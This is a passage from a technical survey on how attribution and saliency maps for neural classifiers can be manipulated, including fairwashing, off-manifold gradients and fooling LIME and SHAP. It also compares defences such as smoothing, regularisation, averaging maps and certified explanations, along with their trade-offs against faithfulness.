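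| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |

The counts are averages over ten networks. Gender became unimportant under all six methods, but this evidence is less varied than it appears because five of them use gradients. Even the SHAP version here, Expected Gradients, uses them to approximate Shapley values. Gender ranked slightly higher under LIME, which uses no gradients, than under the other five.

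Retraining also changed the networks' predictions. Over ten combinations of dataset and feature, accuracy on unseen data fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, but the old and new networks disagreed about 7 to 19 percent of people. Some of the drop in gender's rank may therefore have occurred because the networks relied on it less. Dimanov and colleagues argue that the retrained networks still used the hidden feature, because these networks were more accurate than ones trained with that feature held constant. Six standard measures of unfairness rose in some cases and fell in others, with no consistent pattern.

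A network can hide a feature in this way because the penalty applies only at the training examples. If gender takes two values in the data, the network's output can be flat around each value and still differ between men and women. The saliency map is then zero for gender. Integrated Gradients would still detect the difference if its path ran from one value to the other, so flatness at the data points probably doesn't fully explain why gender also lost rank under that method.

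### Derivatives that the data leave open

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives a geometric reason why such manipulation is possible. Real data usually lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs. For example, most combinations of pixel values look like static, not photographs. (This data surface is unrelated to the level surfaces of the curvature theorem.) A model's predictions on the data surface determine its derivatives along the surface, but not its derivatives in directions that point off it.

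Suppose that a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are the readings of two thermometers that always agree. All the data then lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$. For any number $c$, the model

$$f_c(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

makes the same prediction for every real input, because the bracket is zero on the line. Its gradient splits into a part along the line and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\nabla f_c = (1-c,\; c) = \big(\tfrac12, \tfrac12\big) + \big(\tfrac12 - c\big)\,(1, -1)$$

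The data determine the first part, but the second depends entirely on $c$, which can't be determined from any amount of training or test data on the line. With $c=0$ only the first thermometer matters, with $c=1$ only the second matters, and with $c=-9$ the map is $(10, -9)$.

With $d$ dimensions along the data surface and $D$ in total, an attacker can choose $D-d$ components of the gradient at every data point. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that agrees with the first everywhere on the surface and whose saliency map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most

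$$\frac{d}{D}$$

when all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5. They prove the same for gradient × input and ε-LRP. The bound can be weak for a map in which a few pixels have high scores and the rest are near zero, since its mean square may already be below $d/D$. But the construction behind it is stronger than the bound, because it matches the target exactly in every direction off the surface.

They also give the example of a lender whose classifier decides mainly by gender. The lender adds a feature for the applicant's tax, which in this example is always 40 percent of income. The classifier can then give income and tax enormous weights that cancel for every real applicant. Its decisions stay the same, but gradient × input ranks income and tax far above gender.

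For neural networks, Anders and colleagues approximated the construction by retraining. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the retrained networks produced attribution maps shaped like the number 42. The maps' structural similarity to that target was around 0.8, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They state that a single retrained network produced the target under the saliency map, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although their appendix lists a separate accuracy for each method.

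Ordinary training leaves much of the gradient pointing off the surface even without an attacker. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated handwritten digits that lie exactly on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 dimensions. They then projected each gradient onto the surface. For a standard network, the projection was on average 0.31 times as long as the gradient, compared with about 0.10 for random vectors. Squaring 0.31 gives about 0.10, so roughly nine tenths of a typical gradient's squared length came from the part pointing off the surface. Adversarial training raised the average ratio to 0.68.

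### Which methods inherit the freedom

A saliency map shows the gradient at the data point, including the part that points off the surface. Gradient × input multiplies this part by the input but does not remove it. SmoothGrad adds noise in every direction, so it evaluates the gradient almost entirely at points off the surface, where the data do not determine the model's output. The path of Integrated Gradients usually leaves the surface, since a half-darkened photograph is not a typical photograph. Keeping the path on the surface doesn't help, because the gradient at each point still has a part that points off the surface, which the data do not determine.

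All these methods are therefore open to manipulation, but one manipulation need not affect them all. It also matters how far from the data the altered gradient extends. Consider a third thermometer model,

$$f(x) = x_1 + 0.01\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{x_2-x_1}{0.01}\Big)$$

which also predicts $x_1$ for every real input and never differs from $x_1$ by more than 0.01 anywhere. At the input $(1, 1)$ the maps are:

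| Model | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | Saliency map projected onto the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| $x_1$ plus the thin correction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The third model alters the gradient only in a thin layer around the line. The attack works on Integrated Gradients because its path happens to run inside that layer, while SmoothGrad mostly samples outside it. The second model alters the gradient everywhere, so all the unprojected maps change together. Its maps are also correct, in the sense that the model uses only $x_2$. They mislead only a reader who assumes that predictions on real data could confirm what the maps show.

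The ImageNet results of Heo and colleagues fit the idea that an attacker has to give up more when the attribution method uses a wider average. They tried to move a VGG-19's SmoothGrad maps to the frame by training against the plain gradient, and the model lost about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) before the maps looked convincing.

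In text classifiers, by contrast, changing the model fooled SmoothGrad but had little effect on Integrated Gradients. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020; a different Wang from the author of the ImageNet transfer test) combined a sentiment classifier with a small network that has almost no effect on predictions but a large gradient on the first word. The first word then ranked highest in 99.5 percent of sentences under gradient × input and 98.3 percent under SmoothGrad, up from about 8 percent for both. Under Integrated Gradients, the percentage rose only from 2.2 to 2.8.

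The sum rule for Integrated Gradients may explain this. If the added network hardly changes the output at either end of the path, the scores it contributes must add up to nearly zero. If its whole contribution falls on one word, no other scores can cancel it, so it must be small. The rule gives less protection against a picture of the number 42, which spreads over many pixels whose positive and negative scores can cancel. It also gives less protection when the original scores are small. When Wang, Tuyls and colleagues retrained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest in 48 percent of sentences under Integrated Gradients.

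### Projecting the map onto the data surface

Two models that agree on the surface must have the same derivatives along it. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions along the surface at $x$, then

$$P\,\nabla \tilde g(x) = P\,\nabla g(x)$$

for the original model $g$ and any manipulated model $\tilde g$ that agrees with it on the surface. Projecting the map therefore removes everything the attacker could choose freely. In the lender example, the original weights for gender, income and tax were $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. After projection, both classifiers give about $(0.90, 0.09, 0.03)$, so the reliance on gender is visible again.

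For images, Anders and colleagues had to estimate the surface. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they fitted a flat 30-dimensional patch through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 photographs are too sparse for that, so they trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress images and reconstruct them. The whole procedure took about 48 hours on four GPUs. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike. When they retrained a network to change the projected maps, those maps moved far less towards the target than ordinary maps had.

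They say the estimation takes a lot of computation and is difficult for a dataset such as ImageNet. The guarantee is also weaker for Integrated Gradients, because it holds only if the baseline and every point on the path lie on the data surface. In practice, they used the projection at the input for the whole path.

Projection also loses information. In the thermometer example it always gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, so it cannot show which thermometer the model's output would follow if one of them broke. A map also isn't a good explanation just because it lies along the surface. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector along the surface would look structured too, although it has nothing to do with the model.

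### Fooling LIME and SHAP

LIME and KernelSHAP need no gradient, but they query the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this with a classifier that applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to inputs that look artificial. The explanation then describes the harmless rule.

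They tested this on criminal records from Florida (the COMPAS dataset), crime statistics for US communities, and German credit applications. In each case the discriminatory rule used only race or gender. The harmless rule used a single irrelevant feature or, for the credit data, loan payments relative to income.

| Dataset | LIME ranks the harmless feature first | SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
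|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The LIME attack changed no decisions on held-out people and communities. The SHAP attack sometimes misclassified real inputs as artificial, which changed up to a quarter of its decisions. It also worked less well when the harmless rule used two features, removing race from first place in only 67 percent of the COMPAS cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's sum rule, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

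Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP on the COMPAS data, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Slack and colleagues give no rates for these cross-tests. The difference probably comes from how the two methods create artificial inputs. In Slack and colleagues' setup, LIME adds random noise to every feature, whereas SHAP keeps some features unchanged and replaces the rest with typical values from the data. A classifier trained to detect noise may therefore classify SHAP's inputs as real and apply the discriminatory rule to them.

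This attack is nearly the reverse of the thin correction in the thermometer example, which misled methods that use only points very near the data, while methods that sample widely gave almost the right answer. A smooth version of Slack and colleagues' classifier would follow the discriminatory rule in a small region around each real input, so its saliency map would expose the bias. LIME and SHAP would miss it because they sample further away. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues likewise expect misleading gradients to leave LIME and SHAP unaffected, and they recommend using analysis methods that differ as much as possible. They say it is unclear whether one model could fool every method. The thermometer model $x_2$ fools all the standard methods, but only because the two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data.

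Sarpong and Commey describe a counterpart to projection for Shapley values. It fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones, which keeps the queries on the data surface. Like projection, it requires an estimate of what plausible data look like.

### Why smoothness does not help here

Input attacks exploit curvature, but the thermometer model $x_2$ has none, so its saliency map is the same for every input. It therefore scores perfectly on every bound based on smoothness. It makes the same predictions as $x_1$ on all real data, yet its map is completely different. Smoothness limits how much the gradient differs between neighbouring inputs, but doesn't determine the gradient's direction.

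Curvature matters only if the attacker wants to confine the change to a thin layer. The model with the thin correction has an input Hessian norm of about 150 just off the line, so a limit on that norm would rule out the model. The attacker could then spread the altered gradient over a wider region, which would also affect more attribution methods.

Adversarial training should narrow the attacker's options in another way, by requiring the right prediction at points slightly off the data surface as well as on it. That would fit the higher alignment that Bordt and colleagues measured. But Heo and colleagues still moved the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the frame while keeping both its accuracy and its resistance to attacks on predictions, though they showed this only for one penalty and a few example maps.

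An attacker who changes the input is limited to the model's existing gradients, and a perturbation built for one method may do little to another, whereas an attacker who trains the model can shape the gradients over the whole region that several methods use. This manipulation is also harder to detect, because the auditor has no unaltered model to compare against. Adding random noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation in a test by Heo and colleagues, where an original and a manipulated ResNet-50 lost accuracy in much the same way as the noise increased.

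## Smoothing and combining maps as defences

If attribution attacks succeed because the gradient changes direction sharply near the image, smoothing the gradient to protect one method should also help protect other gradient-based methods. If the methods are instead vulnerable in different directions, an average of several maps should be harder to attack than any one of them. Researchers have tried both defences, and the results provide further evidence about how much geometry the methods share.

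### Softplus smoothing

Dombrowski and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and compute the attribution map on a copy in which softplus replaces every ReLU. An attacker makes the same swap with a large $\beta$, to keep the copy close to the original, while the defender chooses a small $\beta$, about 1, to smooth the ReLUs' kinks.

For example, the smoothed copy of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ is $x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2)$. The attack again moves the input from $(1.02, 1.00)$ to $(1.00, 1.02)$.

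| β | Map before | Map after | Cosine distance | Output of the copy (original: 1.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.02 |
| 100 | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.88) | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| 10 | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| 1 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.0002 | 1.70 |

The map becomes stable, but the output drifts away from the correct value, because softplus returns $(\log 2)/\beta$ at zero, where ReLU returns 0.

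On VGG-16, Dombrowski and colleagues recomputed the maps for images they had already manipulated, using smaller and smaller $\beta$. For all six methods they had attacked, the maps moved away from the attacker's target and back towards the original. This amounts to a transfer test, because the attacker optimised against a nearly unsmoothed network and the target mostly failed to carry over to the same method on a smoothed copy. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect, which fits the chest radiograph results, where an attack on Integrated Gradients could not steer SmoothGrad.

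Softplus smoothing and SmoothGrad are provably equivalent only for a network with one layer. For deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues rely on the visual similarity of the maps. The procedures differ in those networks because SmoothGrad adds noise once, at the input, and that noise reaches all the neurons together, while softplus smooths each neuron separately.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with 100 targeted attacks, using $\beta = 0.8$ for softplus smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. In most cases the smoothed map resembled the target less than an unsmoothed map did, even though the attack changed the image at least as much. The two defences were about equally robust, but softplus smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 of each.

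The attacks on softplus-smoothed maps may have been too weak. They ran for 200 or 500 steps on five of the six methods, whereas most attacks on unsmoothed maps ran for 1,500. The SmoothGrad attacks also ran for 1,500 steps, so a short search probably isn't the whole reason that smoothing helped, but this evidence comes from one optimiser on one network.

### Penalising curvature during training

Smooth Surface Regularization, the penalty that Wang and colleagues put on the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, changes the classifier itself. That Hessian is zero almost everywhere for the raw score of a ReLU network, so they use the Hessian of the training loss. The loss includes a softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities and is curved even when the scores are linear. The penalty, based on a formula by Singla and colleagues, takes five steps:

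1. Within one linear piece of the network, write the class scores as $z = W^\top x + b$. Each column of $W$ is the gradient of one class score.
2. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $W(p-y)$.
3. Differentiate again, treating $W$ as constant. This gives the Hessian $W(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W^\top$.
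4. Factor the middle matrix as $MM^\top$ and set $B = WM$. The Hessian is then $BB^\top$, and its non-zero eigenvalues are those of the much smaller matrix $B^\top B$. For CIFAR-10, this means a 10 by 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 by 3,072 one.
5. Add the largest eigenvalue to the loss, multiplied by a weight (0.3 in their experiments) and a scaling constant of one million.

They compared this with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, an earlier method that searches for harmful perturbations during training and penalises instability in Integrated Gradients. The table shows average cosine distances after direct top-k attacks on CIFAR-10 images, converted from areas under the curve as before. The accuracies are for the training data.

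| Training | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient | Accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 81.2% | 11 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 82.9% | 14 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 49.5% | 26 |

The protection carries over between methods, as the shared-geometry account predicts. Smooth Surface Regularization uses the gradient only at the training image, yet it lowered the distance by 42 to 44 percent for the three averaging methods, slightly more than for the saliency map (36 percent). IG-NORM targets Integrated Gradients but stabilised all four methods. However, the network trained with it reached only 49.5 percent accuracy in the best of several attempts, and it may have been stable because a network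 that has learned so little has few sharp turns to exploit.

It is less clear that the penalty works by removing curvature of the kind attackers use. With two classes, probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and class gradients $w_1$ and $w_2$, the Hessian in step 3 has a single non-zero eigenvalue:

$$p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

The formula leaves out kinks, because step 3 holds $W$ constant. The eigenvalue is also small when the prediction is confident, even if a kink lies right beside the image. At $p = 0.99$, it is about 25 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. With two classes, the loss gradient within a linear piece always lies along $w_1 - w_2$, so a perturbation can change only its length. With ten classes, its direction can also change, but it remains a combination of the ten class gradients. The penalty's benefit is therefore probably indirect. For example, keeping gradients short at every training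 image may limit large jumps between those images, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

### Flat regions of parameter space

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, get a smoother model without any penalty, by raising the learning rate. Training adjusts the weights in steps, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets their size. If the loss curves steeply as the weights change, large steps overshoot, so training with a large $\eta$ can settle only in flat regions. An earlier result for squared-error loss puts this as

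$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) \le \frac{2}{\eta}$$

where $G_\theta$ approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

Flatness in the weights carries over to the input because the first layer multiplies the two together. If its weight matrix is $\theta_1$, changing the input by $\delta$ affects this layer exactly as if the weights had changed by

$$\Delta\theta_1 = \frac{\theta_1\,\delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

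A network whose output barely reacts to small weight changes must therefore barely react to small input changes. Adding up similar terms for all layers gives, on average over the data, a bound of the form

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x) \le \frac{2}{\eta\, c(x)}$$

where $G_x$ is the corresponding matrix for the input and $c(x)$ depends on the size of each layer's signals, weights and sensitivity to the input. The argument assumes that training has nearly converged and that $c(x)$ does not fall as $\eta$ rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the second assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

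For a classifier, $G_x$ is the same matrix $W(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W^\top$ that Smooth Surface Regularization penalises. A high learning rate therefore acts like that penalty without the extra computation, and both ignore the kinks. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the omitted part of the Hessian is negligible because the network gives its predicted class a probability near 1. But as that probability approaches 1, $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ shrinks at the same rate as the omitted part, so a high probability alone doesn't show which is larger. They also cite measurements in which the part they keep accounts for the largest eigenvalues.

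They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For ResNet-50, the high learning rate was 0.5 and the ordinary one 0.005. Sensitivity is the largest distance that an attack finds between the maps before and after, with both maps scaled to length one. A value of 0 means no change, and perpendicular maps score about 1.41. (The measure also subtracts a very small penalty for changes in the output.)

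| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activation, used from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
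| Smoother activation, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. The smoother activation is softplus with $\beta = 1$ for ResNet-50, and for ViT-B/16 it is GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU.

The high learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty on the input gradient, and the penalty made training roughly four times slower. The high learning rate also reduced the sensitivity of other methods on ResNet-50, from 0.12 to 0.04 for gradient × input, from 0.10 to 0.05 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.10 to 0.04 for DeepLIFT and from 0.22 to 0.05 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM depends mainly on first derivatives of the feature maps, and $G_x$ consists of first derivatives of the class scores. A high learning rate may therefore stabilise Grad-CAM by shrinking first derivatives in general rather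 than by smoothing the gradient.

The improvement did not extend to every method on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-18, the high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the gradient from 0.35 to 0.24 and that of Grad-CAM from 0.27 to 0.08, but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14 and that of DeepLIFT from 0.06 to 0.13. Mehrpanah and colleagues also report that the sensitivities of different methods are highly correlated on Imagenette. This suggests that the methods tend to be vulnerable together, but it is not evidence that one perturbation would disturb them all, because each sensitivity was measured with a separate direct attack.

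These attacks may also have been weak. Those on gradient-based maps took only ten steps and ran on the ReLU network rather than a softplus copy. The maps explain log-probabilities, so the optimiser still gets a signal through the softmax. Mehrpanah and colleagues consider this an advantage because it makes the test simpler and more realistic. But in ResNet-50 that signal gives no information about nearby kinks. A search on a softplus copy might find larger changes, so the low sensitivity of 0.10 is worth checking this way.

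### Attention maps behave differently

Some attribution methods for vision transformers use the attention weights between image patches instead of gradients. A softmax makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to one, so an attacker can only move attention from some patches to others.

Mehrpanah and colleagues show that how much an attacker can change an attention map depends on the lowest entropy the attention layer can reach. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal and low when a few patches receive most of the attention. If the layer can only produce nearly equal weights, no attack can change the map much. High learning rates lower this minimum entropy, so they should make attention maps easier to attack.

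The experiments on ViT-B/16 are consistent with this. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention-based methods with standard attention and with a version that replaces the softmax with GELU.

| Method | Softmax, ordinary rate | Softmax, high rate | No softmax, ordinary rate | No softmax, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
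| Attention rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Attention flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

Attention rollout and attention flow trace attention through successive layers. With the softmax, the high learning rate left one attention-based method unchanged and made the others more sensitive, although it made the same architecture's gradient-based maps more robust. The geometry that the gradient methods share evidently does not extend to attention weights.

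Mehrpanah and colleagues say that removing the softmax restores the benefit, but it did so for three of the five methods. Even without the softmax, four of the five were more sensitive than with standard attention and an ordinary learning rate. They present the change as a way to test their explanation, not as a finished defence, and they saw the benefit only with GELU.

### Averaging several methods

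Rieger and Hansen defend a network by averaging maps from different methods, without smoothing. They compute maps with LRP, guided backpropagation and the saliency method, and rescale each to sum to one before averaging. They left out Integrated Gradients because it takes about thirty times as much computation.

The attacker in their test knows the network, the three methods and the weights in the average, and attacks the average directly. These are the results of targeted attacks on 100 photographs:

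| Map attacked | Rise in correlation with the target | Rise in overlap of top 10% of pixels | Mean squared change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single methods (range over four) | 0.74–0.82 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.0027–0.0110 |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

Averaging helps when the methods are sensitive to different perturbations. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the average of $J$ maps by

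$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bar H_j\,\delta$$

where $\bar H_j$ gives the response of method $j$, as the averaged Hessians did for the gradient-based methods. Suppose each method has a single sensitive direction: moving the image along $v_j$ changes the map along $u_j$, and all the methods are equally sensitive. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between any two of the $v_j$, and also between any two of the $u_j$. The largest change an attacker can cause in the average, as a share of the largest change in a single map, is then

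$$\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}$$

With three unrelated methods ($\rho = 0$), this is one third. It rises to two thirds at $\rho = 0.5$ and to 1 when the methods share the same directions, so averaging then gives no protection. Rescaling the maps also matters, because otherwise an attacker could inflate one method's scores until they dominated the average.

By this reasoning, LRP probably contributes most to the defence. The saliency map and guided backpropagation can both change abruptly at the same kink, where LRP with positive weights hardly changes. An average of the saliency map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad would probably protect less, since on ResNet-50 an attack on the saliency map disturbed the other two about as much as direct attacks did. Rieger and Hansen did not compare mixtures with different amounts of transfer, so this is a prediction.

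Low transfer also gives limited protection, because a perturbation designed for several methods may succeed even when an attack built for one fails on the others. With three unrelated methods, an attacker can divide the perturbation equally among the three sensitive directions. Each map then changes by $1/\sqrt3$, or 58 percent, of what an attack of the same total length on that map alone could achieve.

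Another of Rieger and Hansen's experiments suggests that such joint perturbations exist. Their attacker tried to remove all relevance from a central square covering a quarter of the image. After the attack, the square kept 1 to 6 percent of its original relevance under single methods and 14 percent under the average. They stress that the average preserved far more, but 14 percent is still very little. The square's share of the average map fell from 0.37 to 0.051, so its shares of the three component maps add up to only 0.153. Before the attack, those shares were 0.34 for the saliency map, 0.41 for guided backpropagation and 0.37 for LRP. Each must therefore have fallen by more than half, which means that one perturbation removed most of the square's relevance in all three maps.

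The main result may also overstate how well averaging defends against attacks. The attack on the average changed the images only about half as much as the attack on the saliency map, and about an eighth as much as the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take the small change as a sign that averaging removes vulnerabilities, but it could equally mean that the search stopped early and that a more persistent attacker would get past 0.54.

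### Certified maps

Every defence described so far could fail against a better optimiser. A certificate is a guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change some property of the map. It holds whichever attribution method the attacker targeted, so it covers transferred and joint attacks as well as direct ones.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels for 12 attribution methods. The procedure makes 100 copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and computes a map for each copy. In each map, it labels the top K percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". It certifies a pixel's label if the pixel gets that label in more than 75 percent of the noisy copies, after allowing for sampling error, and otherwise abstains.

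The guarantee follows from how slowly a Gaussian cloud changes when its centre moves. Suppose a share $\tau$ of the cloud gives a pixel the label "important". If an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the share can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the majority label stays the same, as long as

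$$\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, the limit is 0.10. The share may still drop below 75 percent on the altered image, and the procedure would then abstain, but it would not certify the opposite label. This also helps a user who has only the altered image, because if the attack was smaller than 0.10, the original lies within the certified distance and each certified pixel has the same majority label in both images.

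The limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation and is very small for photographs. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, a length of 0.10 lets an attacker change about 650 of an image's 150,000 values by one brightness level each. Changing every value by 8 levels, which many attacks are allowed to do, gives a length of about 12, or 120 times the limit. The largest radius that Anani and colleagues tested was 0.22.

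A larger radius requires more noise or a stricter threshold, and both make certification harder. At a threshold of 95 percent, the procedure certified almost nothing for most methods, partly because it sampled only 100 copies. Even if all 100 agree, Anani and colleagues can conclude only that the true share of agreement is at least about 93 percent, at the 99.9 percent confidence level they use.

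Certifying a map requires computing it 100 times. This takes 100 gradients for a saliency map and 5,000 for Integrated Gradients, if each map averages 50 gradients. RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the effect on the output, uses 6,000 masks per map, so a certificate takes 600,000 evaluations of the network. Because certification takes so much computation, Anani and colleagues used only 100 images.

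For maps computed at the input layer, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. The saliency map, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation had almost none. This fits the shared-geometry account, since all four rely on the gradient or a close variant of it, while LRP mostly uses the rule for positive weights. But a lack of certificates does not prove an attack exists. Noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ moves an image a distance of about 58, so to be certified, a pixel's rank must withstand noise several hundred times larger than the perturbation the certificate covers.

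### Robustness and faithfulness

A map that is the same for every image is perfectly robust but gives no information about the model. A defence that makes a map more robust may therefore make it less faithful, meaning less accurate as a description of how the deployed model reaches its predictions.

When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50, its accuracy fell from 77 to 10 percent, chance level for ten classes, while its maps became almost impossible to change. Users of this defence would still get predictions from the ReLU network, but the maps would explain a copy that can no longer classify. The cause is probably the drift in the $\max$ example, repeated across many layers. Rieger and Hansen similarly object that using one network to classify and another to explain defeats the purpose of an explanation. A user can at least check that the smoothed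 copy predicts the same class with similar confidence.

SmoothGrad explains a blurred version of the model, and a certified map also discards the scores and keeps only each pixel's majority label. Such maps can be useful if the user wants to know what matters across a neighbourhood of the image, but they can mislead about the image itself. For example, at $(1.02, 1.00)$, the $\max$ function depends only on $x_1$, while its softplus copy with $\beta = 1$ gives the two features almost equal credit. If the deployed model switches from one feature to another after a tiny change, the smoothed map hides a fact that an auditor may want to know.

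An average of methods does not describe any single function, and it loses the sum rule of Integrated Gradients. Its quality also depends on which methods it includes. Guided backpropagation makes up a third of Rieger and Hansen's average, but Wang and colleagues excluded it from their study because it may not be sensitive to the model. Some of the average's stability could therefore come from a method that reacts more to edges in the photograph than to the classifier.

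Rieger and Hansen also compared maps with the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. On ResNet-50, the cosine similarity was 0.66 for an average of methods, 0.65 for SmoothGrad and 0.45 for the saliency map. Averaged and smoothed maps therefore agreed more closely with people's judgements, but if a classifier relies on the background, an accurate map should disagree with those judgements.

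Attention maps can be robust because they contain little information. In the ViT-B/16 with softmax attention and an ordinary learning rate, the average entropy was 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27. The weights were almost equal across patches, so the maps were hard to change but showed very little.

Anani and colleagues found something similar when they computed saliency and guided backpropagation maps at the last spatial layer of convolutional networks. These maps had the most certified pixels of any method because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four photographs arranged in a square, they highlighted the right photograph no better than chance. They still did well in a common faithfulness test, which deletes the top-ranked pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the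 image whether or not those pixels mattered. LRP and RISE, computed at the input layer, did well on certified pixels and in both tests.

Training a smoother model avoids the mismatch between map and model, because the smoother network also makes the predictions. However, it requires retraining and sometimes reduces accuracy, as IG-NORM shows. On Imagenette, the high learning rate improved both accuracy and robustness for gradient-based maps, but Mehrpanah and colleagues have not yet tested it on the full ImageNet dataset or on pretrained transformers.
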